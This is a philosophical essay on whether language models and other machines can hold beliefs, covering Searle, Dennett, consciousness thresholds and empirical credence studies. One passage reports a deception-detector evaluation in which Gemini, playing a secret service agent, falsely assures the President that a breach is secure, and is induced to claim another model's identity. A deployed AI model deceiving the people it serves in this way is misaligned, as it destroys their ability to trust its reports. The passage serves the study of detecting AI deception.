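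Richness, in Block's sense, also comes in degrees. He describes a hybrid machine that combines a fairly small table with a few tricks for handling other remarks. People are hybrids too, since most of us remember that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to work out 17 × 8. A system can also move from one method to the other. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network that learned to add numbers the way we add hours on a clock. It first memorised answers, then developed a general method, and finally lost the memorised answers. Block's argument implies that a pure table has no beliefs, but it doesn't establish how much a system must work out before it has any.

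## The Chinese room and the claim that belief needs consciousness

Block denied that his machine had beliefs because it only looked up its replies. That leaves open whether a machine that worked out its replies could have beliefs. Searle thinks that working them out would not give a machine beliefs if it did so only by running a program. He presents his argument, the Chinese room, in the 1980 paper where he also objects to McCarthy's thermostat example.

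### The room

Searle was writing about programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had built to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burned one, and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, such a program could answer that he didn't, even though that isn't stated in the story. Some researchers held that such programs literally understood the stories.

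Searle imagines doing the program's job by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, and he uses an English rulebook to choose which characters to send back, recognising them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the sheets contain stories and questions, or that he is sending back answers as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he understands, but he doesn't know what the Chinese stories are about.

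Searle concludes that a computer running the program understands no more Chinese than he does. The program consists of rules for handling symbols by their shape, and following such rules doesn't give the symbols any meaning. In his terms, the program has syntax but no semantics. He adds that the computer's understanding is zero rather than partial. If he is right, belief can't grow gradually as programs improve, because a better program only adds more rules of the same kind.

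Some researchers at Berkeley reply that Searle is just one part of a system that includes the rulebook and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His saying so in English doesn't settle the matter, because if we asked him in Chinese what the man ordered, he would write the characters for "hamburger". Searle says the part of him that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle comes after which, but his opponents deny this. He can fairly complain that their only reason for crediting the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers, when he devised the room to question whether right answers are enough.

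Others suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, much as Dennett gave his thermostat an eye and an ear. Searle replies that the camera would only send him more Chinese symbols. He wouldn't know that they came from a camera, or that the symbols he sent out moved the robot's arm. On function-based theories of content, though, nobody inside has to know this, just as no cell in a frog's eye has to know anything about flies. Searle's stronger point is that anyone who asks for a camera has already given up the claim that a program alone is enough.

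A third suggestion was a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man carrying out this simulation with water pipes, opening and closing valves that correspond to the connections between the cells. He says that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of activity in the brain but not the brain's power to produce understanding. He doesn't say what this power is. Without an account of it, the example is weak evidence that the simulation wouldn't understand Chinese, since no single nerve cell understands Chinese either.

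Searle also thinks that knowing a system's mechanism can show that it has no beliefs. He agrees that we could not resist crediting a robot with beliefs if it behaved just like a person, but he thinks we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. He says we credit apes and dogs with beliefs because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because their bodies are made of similar stuff to ours. So in his view, learning that nerve cells produce an animal's behaviour would not show that it has no beliefs.

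### Intrinsic and as-if intentionality

In later work, Searle compares three remarks a woman might make: that she is thirsty, that her lawn is thirsty, and that a certain French sentence means "I am very thirsty". Her own thirst has intrinsic intentionality, Searle's name for original intentionality, because it is a desire for a drink regardless of what anyone else thinks. The French sentence really has a meaning, but derives it from French speakers. The lawn has only what Searle calls as-if intentionality, which means that it has no intentionality and we merely talk as if it wanted water.

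To use this division, we need to know what makes a state's intentionality intrinsic. Searle pointed in 1980 to the causal powers of the brain. In 1990 he proposed a more definite condition, the connection principle, under which a state is mental only if it is conscious or could become conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) gives a simplified version of his argument:

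1. Every intentional state represents its object in one way rather than another, for example as Cicero and not as Tully.
2. Only conscious states, and dispositions to have conscious states, can represent an object in one way rather than another.
3. Therefore every intentional state is either conscious or a disposition to have conscious states.

Searle supports step 2 by arguing that no facts about unconscious brain processes or behaviour could settle how someone represents a thing. A gradualist can answer that behaviour partly settles it. For example, Lois Lane hopes to meet Superman but doesn't know that he is Clark Kent, so she searches the sky and ignores Clark at the next desk. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, complain that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything else that would separate original intentionality from the fake kind.

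The principle also depends on what "could become conscious" means. Searle uses the principle to deny that many of the unconscious rules in theories of vision and language are mental, because nobody could ever become conscious of them. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether such rules count as mental. Fodor and Lepore argue that no reading of "could" makes the principle plausible while still excluding these rules.

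Suppose a stroke has cut a woman off from her memory of her wedding, and only surgery could restore it. If the possibility of surgery makes the memory accessible to consciousness, it is hard to say why some future operation couldn't make the rules of grammar conscious as well. If it doesn't, then on this view her memory stops being about her wedding until she has the operation.

### Aboutness from experience

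Other philosophers argue that aboutness comes from experience, or phenomenal consciousness. A creature is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that creature, as there is for a person tasting a lemon.

Horgan and Tienson (2002) reject the common view that experience and aboutness are independent. On that view, an itch has a feel but isn't about anything, while a belief is about something but needn't have a feel. They point out that someone who sees a red pen on a table sees the red as belonging to an object at a certain place in the room, so the experience presents the world as being a certain way. They also think that thoughts have a feel. "Visiting relatives can be boring" has two meanings, and they expect a reader to experience them differently, even though the words sound the same.

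Their main argument compares two creatures whose experiences are exactly alike throughout their lives. One might be a woman lying on a beach, and the other a brain in a vat that a computer stimulates in the same way. The scene looks the same to both, so their perceptions share much of their content. Both also feel that they accept what they seem to see, so they share beliefs about it. These beliefs, together with the feel of their other thoughts, give them many more beliefs in common. If this is right, experience alone settles much of what they believe.

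The philosopher Robert Wilson tested the claim about thoughts on himself. He thought that George Bush was President, and the thought came with sights and sounds from television. After wandering round the room, he had the same thought again with nothing like the same experience. Bailey and Richards argue more generally, in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality* (2013), that Horgan and Tienson haven't shown that experience and content vary together as closely as their argument needs.

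Even if the argument works, it shows only that experience is enough for aboutness. It doesn't show that experience is necessary, just as the fact that all whales are mammals doesn't show that all mammals are whales. A threshold requires that nothing can be about anything without experience.

Another argument does support the converse. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so physical facts don't seem to settle whether a person is thinking about the rabbit or its parts. But we definitely think about rabbits, not their parts, so something else must settle it, and what it is like to think about a rabbit is a natural candidate.

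If the physical facts leave open what we are thinking and experience settles it, then experience must be something beyond the physical facts. Anyone who thinks that people are wholly physical therefore has to reject part of this argument. Dennett would reject the claim that there is always a definite fact about what we are thinking.

The other main difficulty for the claim that belief needs consciousness is that people have beliefs they aren't thinking about. A man in dreamless sleep still believes that monkeys like bananas, though he is having no experience that could make this belief a belief about monkeys. Searle answers with his connection principle, and Angela Mendelovici and Uriah Kriegel, who both hold that aboutness comes from experience, give two other answers.

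| Philosopher | The sleeper's belief | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | It is about monkeys because it disposes him to have conscious thoughts about them | A man may consciously think that women are as able as men, but treat them as if he believed the opposite |
| Mendelovici | It isn't an intentional state, though his conscious thoughts can be | Most of what we ordinarily call beliefs aren't intentional states |
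| Kriegel | It is about monkeys because a perfectly rational interpreter who knew all the other facts would interpret it that way | A creature that is never conscious might have beliefs too |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Mendelovici's disagreement with Searle may be partly verbal, since both can accept that the sleeper has the disposition and differ only over whether to call it an intentional state. Kriegel's proposal makes a bigger difference, because the sleeper's belief gets its content from the experiences of an interpreter who need only be possible. This preserves the claim that all aboutness comes from experience, but it seems to give up the threshold. If the interpreter would make sense of an unconscious robot by ascribing beliefs to it, the robot would have beliefs with derived content. The result is close to Dennett's intentional stance.

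### The argument for a sharp threshold

Someone who thinks that intentional states depend on consciousness can argue for a sharp threshold as follows:

1. Nothing has intentional states unless it is conscious.
2. Consciousness has no borderline cases.
3. Therefore there is a sharp line between systems that have intentional states and systems that don't.

At some point in evolution, then, a creature with intentional states must have had parents with none. This conclusion doesn't follow if we weaken premise 1 to Searle's "is conscious or could become so", because "could" may be vague even if "conscious" is not. A sleeping adult could become conscious if someone shook him, and an embryo could if it went on growing, with many cases in between. A defender of a sharp threshold must say either that only conscious states are about anything, as Mendelovici does, or that a creature must have been conscious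 at least once to have intentional states.

The usual support for premise 2 is a comparison between consciousness and a light. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies*, accepts that experience can be more or less intense, just as a light can be bright or dim, but a dim light is still on. *The Negative Semantic Argument*, a post on a philosophy blog, accepts that someone can be only partly awake, but adds that there is definitely something it is like to be partly awake. So examples of drowsiness or faint sensation show that consciousness comes in degrees, but not that it has borderline cases.

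Michael Antony tries to explain why we can't imagine a borderline case of consciousness. To imagine borderline baldness, we picture a series of heads with slightly different amounts of hair. He finds nothing comparable to vary for consciousness, because anything with a felt quality or a point of view is already conscious. We could vary the number of nerve cells, but our concept of consciousness doesn't include what consciousness is made of, so we can't use it to work out which numbers would be borderline.

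Simon thinks Antony's requirement faces serious objections and proposes another. Whenever a case is borderline, he says, some description of it can show a competent speaker why. For example, we can see why a man is borderline tall when we learn that he is five foot ten and standing among men of ordinary height. Simon then appeals to zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically like us but have no experience. If we can conceive of them without contradiction, then any purely physical description could fit a creature that definitely has no experience, so it can't show us that a creature is borderline conscious. A description of how things feel to the creature can't show this either, because it implies that the creature is conscious. He concludes that there are no borderline cases of consciousness.

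Accepting premise 2 has large consequences. Antony argues in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006) that if our concept of consciousness is sharp and correct, common theories that tie consciousness to complex physical or functional properties are false.

### Schwitzgebel's case for borderline consciousness

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues in the other direction, from the physical basis of consciousness to the existence of borderline cases. There are four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line, or some cases are borderline. He finds it hard to believe that nothing is conscious or that everything is. Even someone who thinks every electron is conscious must usually say which combinations of particles are conscious as wholes, and so must again choose between a sharp line and borderline cases.

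A sharp line might mark a large, sudden change, as when water freezes and many of its properties change together. We don't always find this with consciousness. People waking from sleep or anaesthesia pass through intermediate states, animals' abilities form a rough continuum, and nobody has found a moment when everything changes in a developing fetus or infant. If consciousness appeared suddenly while memory, attention and behaviour hardly changed, it would seem to make very little difference to anything.

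Alternatively, the line might fall between no consciousness and a tiny amount of it. Schwitzgebel asks which animal would have so little. A lizard sees in considerable detail, so if it is conscious at all, its experience is probably much richer than a single grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails. If we keep looking for a simple enough case, we end up with something like a thermostat.

He thinks it is a mistake to expect to be able to imagine what a borderline state is like, because there is nothing definite that it is like. Someone who looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only clearly bald people would see nobody who was borderline bald, even if the crowd included some. He replies to Antony and Simon that we may have an incomplete grasp of consciousness, just as people in 1500 could talk about gold and living things without knowing where the boundaries of either lay.

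A possible borderline case of conscious experience comes from experiments in which an image appears briefly before another covers it. Most people see the first image if it lasts 200 milliseconds, but ordinarily not if it lasts 30. At durations in between, they are often unsure whether they saw anything. They may only be uncertain about their experience, so this doesn't prove that the experience itself was borderline.

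In a more recent essay, *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel extends the argument to machines. According to one leading theory, information becomes conscious when it is available throughout a system. An engineer could build a machine in which some information reached half of the other processes, or nine tenths of them. If the theory is right, we could make as many intermediate cases as we like, even if animal brains contain none.

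Schwitzgebel's argument depends on consciousness having a complex physical or functional basis, which Antony and Simon needn't accept. But if we accept that, he has the better case. Our failure to imagine something is weak evidence that it's impossible when we can explain the failure, and he offers an explanation.

Michael Tye takes both arguments seriously. In a 2021 book, he proposes that the smallest particles of matter have a very basic consciousness, which he calls consciousness*, with no content and no borderline cases. It passes to a larger system only if the particles form representations that are ready to guide thought and action. *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that Tye admits it can be vague whether particles form such a representation. The reviewer would rather accept borderline consciousness,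 as we accept that viruses are borderline cases of life. Tye's view doesn't help the argument for a sharp threshold, because an electron's consciousness* has no content and so isn't a belief, and it can be vague whether a larger system has the right representations.

### If only one premise is true

If intentional states require consciousness and consciousness has borderline cases, there is still a threshold for intentional states, but it is vague. A snail that is borderline conscious may be a borderline case of having intentional states. A system that is definitely unconscious has no beliefs, however complex it is, so a thermostat doesn't have beliefs even to a slight degree.

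Suppose instead that consciousness begins sharply but intentional states don't require it. The first conscious animal then needn't mark a sharp line in the history of belief. Its unconscious ancestors might already have had states that represented food or danger and combined with other states to guide their behavior. A gradualist about belief can therefore agree with everything Antony and Simon say about consciousness, as long as premise 1 is false.

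### Whether all aboutness is derived

Dennett attacks premise 1 by denying that people have the original intentionality that consciousness is supposed to explain. Dennett and Haugeland give the example of a shopping list, whose marks are about milk and eggs only because of how someone uses them. If the shopper memorises the items instead, Dennett says, whatever stores them in the brain has exactly the same status as the marks.

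Dennett argues that the brain's states, like a machine's, get their meaning from something else, in their case natural selection. He imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and sleeps in a capsule inside a robot, which has to find power and avoid danger for hundreds of years. However cleverly the robot pursues its goals, it has them only because of the sleeper's goals. Dennett thinks we are in the robot's position, because evolution built us to preserve our genes.

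Dennett applies the same reasoning to errors. The drinks machine that moves to Panama is right about its first quarter-balboa if a franchise owner there selected it for that job, but its first acceptance means nothing if it arrived by accident. He then supposes that someone carries a man called Jones to a planet with no horses, only "schmorses" that look the same. Defenders of original intentionality say that when Jones sees one, there is a fact about whether he mistakenly thinks it is a horse. Dennett says there is no deeper fact about Jones than about the machine.

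Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), find four claims in Dennett's argument: humans lack original intentionality, they have only derived intentionality, there is no distinction between the two, and original intentionality doesn't exist. They argue that he establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile, since it makes little sense to say that we have only derived intentionality if there is no distinction between derived and original. In their view, words and street signs get their content from thoughts. Even if thoughts got theirs from language instead, they say, the content of language would not be derived.

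Dennett himself sees a difficulty in tracing our intentionality to genes, because theirs is "surely a paradigm case of mere as if intentionality". A road sign gets its meaning from people who mean something by it, but genes and natural selection don't mean anything. Selection may explain how a frog's signal came to be about food, but that wouldn't show that the signal's aboutness comes from the intentionality of something else. On that reading, evolution is the source of original intentionality, and the frog may have some.

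The philosopher David Beisecker argues that Dennett is too quick to dismiss original intentionality. He thinks a theory much like Dennett's own can include it and use it to distinguish grades of mind. This would suit a gradualist better than denying the distinction between original and derived intentionality. The drinks machine's owners decide what counts as its mistakes, but nobody decides that a frog has made a mistake when it snaps at a speck of dust and goes hungry. A gradualist can accept this difference and still allow cases in between, without making any of it depend on consciousness.

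Defenders of premise 1 can reply that the frog's evolutionary history doesn't settle whether its signal is about flies, food or small dark things, whereas a person's thought is specifically about flies. But to conclude from this that belief needs consciousness, they must also show that a belief's content has to be perfectly definite and that experience is what makes it so.

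## What the answers of language models show

Block's machine and Searle's room are imaginary, but anyone can now hold a long and sensible conversation with a language model. A language model is a large artificial neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To write an answer, it picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats.

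A language model that generates the sentence "The patient probably has kidney disease" may only be producing likely text. If it believed this, we would also expect it to recommend a test and accept a bet on the diagnosis at good odds. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested for this kind of consistency by asking whether an observer could infer a single number from some of a model's answers, interpret it as a degree of belief, and use it to predict the model's other answers.

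### Sixteen requests about each case

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases from each of three areas. In one, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In another, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judges one of the players. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and judges which of two groups gave the higher average answer.

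Nine models answered 16 requests about each case. Three requests were for a probability, given as a number, as a phrase such as "somewhat likely", or as one of five ranges. The other 13 were for a decision. One of these was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 covered four probability thresholds, each expressed in three ways. For a threshold of 20 per cent, the three versions were an instruction to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent, a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not, and a statement that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy person. If the probability of disease is *p*, the bet wins 4*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than zero only when *p* is above 20 per cent. The statement implies the same threshold, so a model that maximises its average result should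 make the same decision in all three.

### From answers to a degree of belief

The number that the observer infers is called a latent variable, because nobody sees it directly. Smolin and Wilder call it *z*. It lies between 0 and 1, and they assume that a model has one value of *z* for each case and that its answers are otherwise independent of one another. The probability that the model reports should then scatter around *z*. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability *P* of a yes follows the formula

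ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = α + β ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)).

α and β together determine the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β also determines how sharply it switches there. Smolin and Wilder estimated both parameters for each request from some of the cases, then made predictions for other cases.

They required β to be positive, so a yes always becomes more likely as *z* rises. Without this monotonicity condition, the test would be almost impossible to fail. There are only 8,192 ways to answer 13 yes-or-no questions, so a four-digit number could serve as a code for any of them. Such a code would predict the answers perfectly, but it would not work at all like a degree of belief.

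In an invented example, β is 2 and the model switches exactly at the threshold in its instructions. The table gives the chance that it will screen three patients.

| Degree of belief *z* | Threshold 5% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 20% | Threshold 33.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 50% | 16% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 84% | 50% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 99% | 97% | 88% | 64% |

The chances rise down every column, as monotonicity requires. Suppose we don't know *z* for a new patient, but think these three values equally likely. Suppose the model then chooses to screen the patient at the 10 per cent threshold but not at the 20 per cent threshold. The chance of this pair of answers is 0.50 × 0.84, or about 0.42, if *z* is 0.1. It is the same if *z* is 0.2, but only about 0.12 if *z* is 0.4. The three values now have probabilities of about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.13. Averaging the last column with these weights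 gives a 19 per cent chance that the model will screen the patient at the 33.3 per cent threshold. Averaging the first column in the same way gives a 90 per cent chance at the 5 per cent threshold.

### Strong and weak models

Smolin and Wilder predicted the 13 decisions from the three probability reports, and the reports from the decisions. They scored the predictions by the share of pairs of cases put in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. The strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores rose broadly with general ability. Allowing each case two hidden numbers instead of one hardly improved the predictions.

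They also made the test harder. They fitted the formula to two of the three ways of setting a threshold and predicted answers to the third, then fitted it to two of the three subjects and predicted decisions in the other. In a final test, both the wording and the subject were new. For the strongest models, the predictions still ranked the cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. Predictions for weaker models lost much more accuracy.

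The stated probability alone accounted for over 90 per cent of the predictive success for the best models, but it was a poorer guide to what weak models would do. Weak models were also affected by the wording, and often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action when given a threshold. The wording had little effect on the strongest models, which also came closest to switching where their instructions told them to.

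A much simpler device could match these results on one subject. A hospital's risk calculator might add up points for age, diabetes and blood pressure, convert the total into a probability, and compare it with any threshold a doctor entered. One number would predict all its decisions, yet few people would say that it believes the patient is ill. The calculator handles only one subject, while a strong language model gives answers that fit together on three unrelated subjects, and a formula fitted to two of them works on the third. That is much better evidence of belief by Bennett's standard, since the answers have little in common except what they imply about how likely something is. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

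### What the rising scores measure

The rise in scores looks like evidence for gradualism, but it has to be kept separate from *z*, which is a credence. If anything in the study measures how fully a state counts as a belief, it is how well *z* predicts the answers, not how high *z* is. A strong model with a *z* of 0.5 is unsure whether a patient has kidney disease, but all its answers may fit that number. A weak model might report a probability of 0.95 and then turn down every bet. It sounds more confident than the strong model, but we have less reason to say that it believes what it reports.

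Whether even these scores measure belief depends on what belief is. Someone who thinks that having beliefs just means being predictable in this way can say that the stronger models have them more fully. Otherwise, the scores may only show how well the models express their beliefs. A doctor at the end of a thirty-hour shift might recommend a test at one threshold and refuse it at a lower one. We would say she was too tired to apply her opinion properly, not that she only half had one. Similarly, the weaker models' decisions do vary with *z*, though noisily, and Smolin and Wilder think it is useful to describe these models as having degrees of belief that they don't reliably turn into numbers.

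The trend is little evidence against a threshold, because the scores would rise even if all nine models were on the same side of it. Even the weakest model can discuss a patient in English, so a threshold that depends on language might lie below all nine. If belief requires consciousness, the threshold might lie above all of them.

### Interpretationism and quasi-belief

The scores would measure belief according to interpretationism, a view closely related to Dennett's intentional stance. Smolin and Wilder quote a definition by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), on which a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions sufficiently well by supposing that it is rational and has them. The word "sufficiently" allows for a threshold, so an interpretationist could say that a system has no beliefs until the predictions reach a certain standard. An interpretationist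 could also say that the system has beliefs more fully as the predictions improve.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use interpretationism to explain how a language model can invent a name for something new. This is a problem for the view that models are like photocopiers and that the intentionality of their text is derived from the people who wrote the text they learned from, since none of those people used that name for that thing. If the model has beliefs and intentions, we can explain what the name refers to as we would for a person. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationism doesn't require consciousness for this, or an inner state to match each belief, so anyone who thinks belief requires either will want another explanation.

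In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief", which both sides can use. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term. He says that language models plausibly have quasi-beliefs, which leaves open whether they have beliefs. Dennett suggested much the same in 1971, when he was willing to speak of a chess computer's "belief-analogues".

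Congdon (2025) reports in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers admits even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, has them about the shape of the apartment. Congdon objects that we still need to know whether a language model has a quasi-belief or a real one. That is true, but the term "quasi-belief" was never meant to answer that question. It lets people discuss Smolin and Wilder's results without first agreeing on what belief is, and those results are good evidence that the strongest models have quasi-beliefs about patients and werewolves.

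### Language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that, on most leading theories, some machines already have beliefs. Their examples are language agents, which combine a language model with a program that stores observations, goals and plans as sentences. In a simulated town called Smallville, one agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and included their suggestions in its plans.

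They apply several theories to agents like this one:

- If a belief is a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true, the agent has beliefs, because it acts on what it has stored in ways that help bring about the party.
- Interpretationism gives the same answer, since without the goal of a party there would be little to connect the agent's many conversations.
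- On Schwitzgebel's theory, believing also involves dispositions to have conscious experiences. An agent that is not conscious could still be a borderline believer if it had the other dispositions.
- Many philosophers hold that a belief is a stored representation with the right role in the system. The agent's program stores sentences and uses them to decide what to do.

The last case is the most striking because Fodor's critics doubted that anyone would find sentences in the brain, and here engineers have put them in a file. But the words on Dennett and Haugeland's shopping list also guide what a shopper does, and they have only derived intentionality. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer that the shopper who reads the list is not part of it, whereas the language model that reads the agent's file is part of the agent. This is a fair answer if the model's use of words can give them meaning,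 which Searle would deny.

Agreement among theories is also weaker evidence if they agree only because they leave out the same requirement. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend leaving out consciousness by imagining that we meet an advanced alien species. They think we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while being unsure whether they were conscious. Someone who ties belief to consciousness will say that we should be just as unsure whether they had beliefs. Most people would probably agree with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, but perhaps only because they would assume that the aliens were conscious.

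### Beliefs that change with the role

A language model will say that the Earth orbits the Sun and then, if someone asks it to play Aristotle, say that the Sun orbits the Earth. Congdon thinks a quasi-belief that a single prompt can reverse is better described as a prediction about what fits the context than as a psychological state. Smolin and Wilder's results don't answer this objection. They changed the form of the request but didn't test whether a model's answers would still fit the same *z* when it played someone with different opinions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* treats stable dispositions to act as one of two requirements for having beliefs, and finds the evidence that language models have these dispositions inconclusive.

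People playing a role also say things they don't believe. An actor playing Romeo says he is drinking poison, but he would be alarmed to find real poison in the bottle. We can therefore ask what stays the same when a model plays a role. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. It assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as in a novel. When the researchers told it to stop role-playing and talk about itself, it nearly always said that it was Gemini. It seems to have treated the scene as fiction.

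Smith and colleagues got a different result when they told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. It was then very hard to get the model to say it was Gemini, although convincing evidence could. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it gave up the role more easily. They conclude that the plain statement had changed what the model believed about itself. Such a change would be reasonable, since a language model has little other evidence of who made it. So an answer that changes with context can be a sign of pretence or of a belief that has responded to new information.

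Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tried to measure how far a model adopts the beliefs of a character it plays. For each of 15 characters from the past, they trained a model on 300 answers in the character's voice. Ten of the characters were historical figures, including Darwin, and five were typical people of a past era. The model identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time. They then had it assert something false that the character would have believed, such as that light waves travel through an invisible ether, and asked whether it was sure, since many experts disagreed. It stood by the claim only 14 per cent of the time. In a separate test, it reasoned from such claims in 35 per cent of its answers to related questions.

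Training the model more thoroughly, on the character's worldview and self-descriptions, raised these figures to 62 and 70 per cent. Sturgeon and colleagues found that this also changed the model's inner representations of truth more, though still modestly. An agreeable model might give up even a claim it believed when challenged, so the reasoning test is probably the better evidence. It checks whether the model draws further conclusions from the claim, as people do from their beliefs.

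These figures are more useful to a gradualist than the difference between strong and weak models, because they show variation within a single model. Depending on its training, the model can say the same sentence but defend it and reason from it very little or quite a lot. If a belief has to resist challenge and support reasoning, then the model's states meet these requirements to different extents. Someone who thinks beliefs are stored representations could reply that the model stores both the modern view and the character's view, and that training changes only how often it uses each one.

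### Which thing has the beliefs

A language model's answers when it plays Aristotle contradict its answers when it gives the modern view. This is a problem only if the same thing gives both answers, since two people can disagree without either being inconsistent. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the candidates for what, if anything, has a language model's beliefs.

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
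|---|---|---|
| The model | The network's design and its trained settings | It says contradictory things in different conversations |
| A physical instance | One piece of hardware running the model | One conversation can move between computers, and one computer can handle many conversations |
| A virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on any hardware | The company may switch models halfway through |
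| A thread | The whole conversation, even if the model changes | Its parts may be very different systems |
| A persona | A character with its own outlook | One conversation may contain several, and one persona may appear in many conversations |

*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares a virtual instance, which may sound unreal, to an online shopping cart. Computers around the world may keep track of the cart together, but a shopper can still put things in it and find them there later. Chalmers prefers the thread, because the conversation seems to continue even when the model changes.

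The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. A language model computes each piece of text separately, and Birch argues that only the transcript and the model's settings connect one step with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward the results of its earlier processing. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the step at the 101st piece of text draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. Birch could answer that the model could recompute all of this from the transcript. But a different model would compute something different from the same transcript, so their reply gives Beckmann and Butlin a reason to prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

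Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the believer is a persona, either within one conversation or wherever the same model adopts it. Keeling and Street (2026) argue, against Birch, that the characters people talk to could have beliefs of their own. On these views, the Aristotle character may believe that the Sun goes round the Earth even if the model's usual assistant character doesn't.

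Smolin and Wilder show how one could test some of these proposals. They had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case without stating a probability, then asked for a probability five separate times after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from which passage the model had written. So two copies of a model that have reasoned differently about a case can hold noticeably different views. But answers that followed one passage also helped to predict answers that followed another, though usually less well. What we might call the belief therefore belongs partly to the model and partly to the conversation.

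For an interpretationist, the believer is the candidate whose behaviour we can best predict from a simple and coherent set of beliefs. Choosing a single conversation removes many contradictions, and choosing a persona within it removes more. Congdon suggests a still finer division, in which threads, if they exist at all, exist separately for each piece of text the model produces. If every piece had its own believer, no believer would contradict itself, but we could never use a believer's beliefs to predict what it would say next, so it would be no better a candidate than Dennett's lectern. Goldstein and Lederman therefore also require that we don't divide the system too finely.

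## What the inner workings of language models show

Smolin and Wilder judged language models by their answers alone. Some philosophers think that the way a model produces its answers rules out belief, however well the answers fit together. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give an argument of this kind with two premises:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions and beliefs, including beliefs about what the words mean.
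2. Language models don't have these intentions and beliefs.

They conclude that a model's text means nothing, although readers supply a meaning. To support the first premise, they imagine a woman called Sita who says that a bat is stuck in the window. Whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what she intends. Her intentions and beliefs about words can be implicit, so she needn't be able to state them.

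The second premise rests on how models work. A program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model handles only numbers that stand for them. The same kind of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that nothing in the numbers would show which kind of data they represent. During training, the network predicts tokens and is adjusted to reduce its errors. They argue that any beliefs a model might have would be about which tokens tend to occur together. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train to take, but on their account a model has no memories about trains, only about sequences of tokens.

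### What predicting text can require

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, had already answered this sort of reasoning. They say it confuses what a system is trained to do with how the system does it. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, and people came to track the truth about some things as a by-product. If the argument from token prediction worked, a similar argument would show that people have beliefs only about how to reproduce.

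A system that only predicts text could have a use for the difference between true and false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, point out that false statements tend to occur together. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. They calculate how much a model could gain from this in a simplified world where statements come in pairs, and each pair is either wholly true or filled in at random. If a share ρ of the pairs are true, a model that can tell from the first statement which kind of pair it is reading saves up to

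−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second. The saving is one bit if half the pairs are true. It is only 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are, but training rewards small improvements too.

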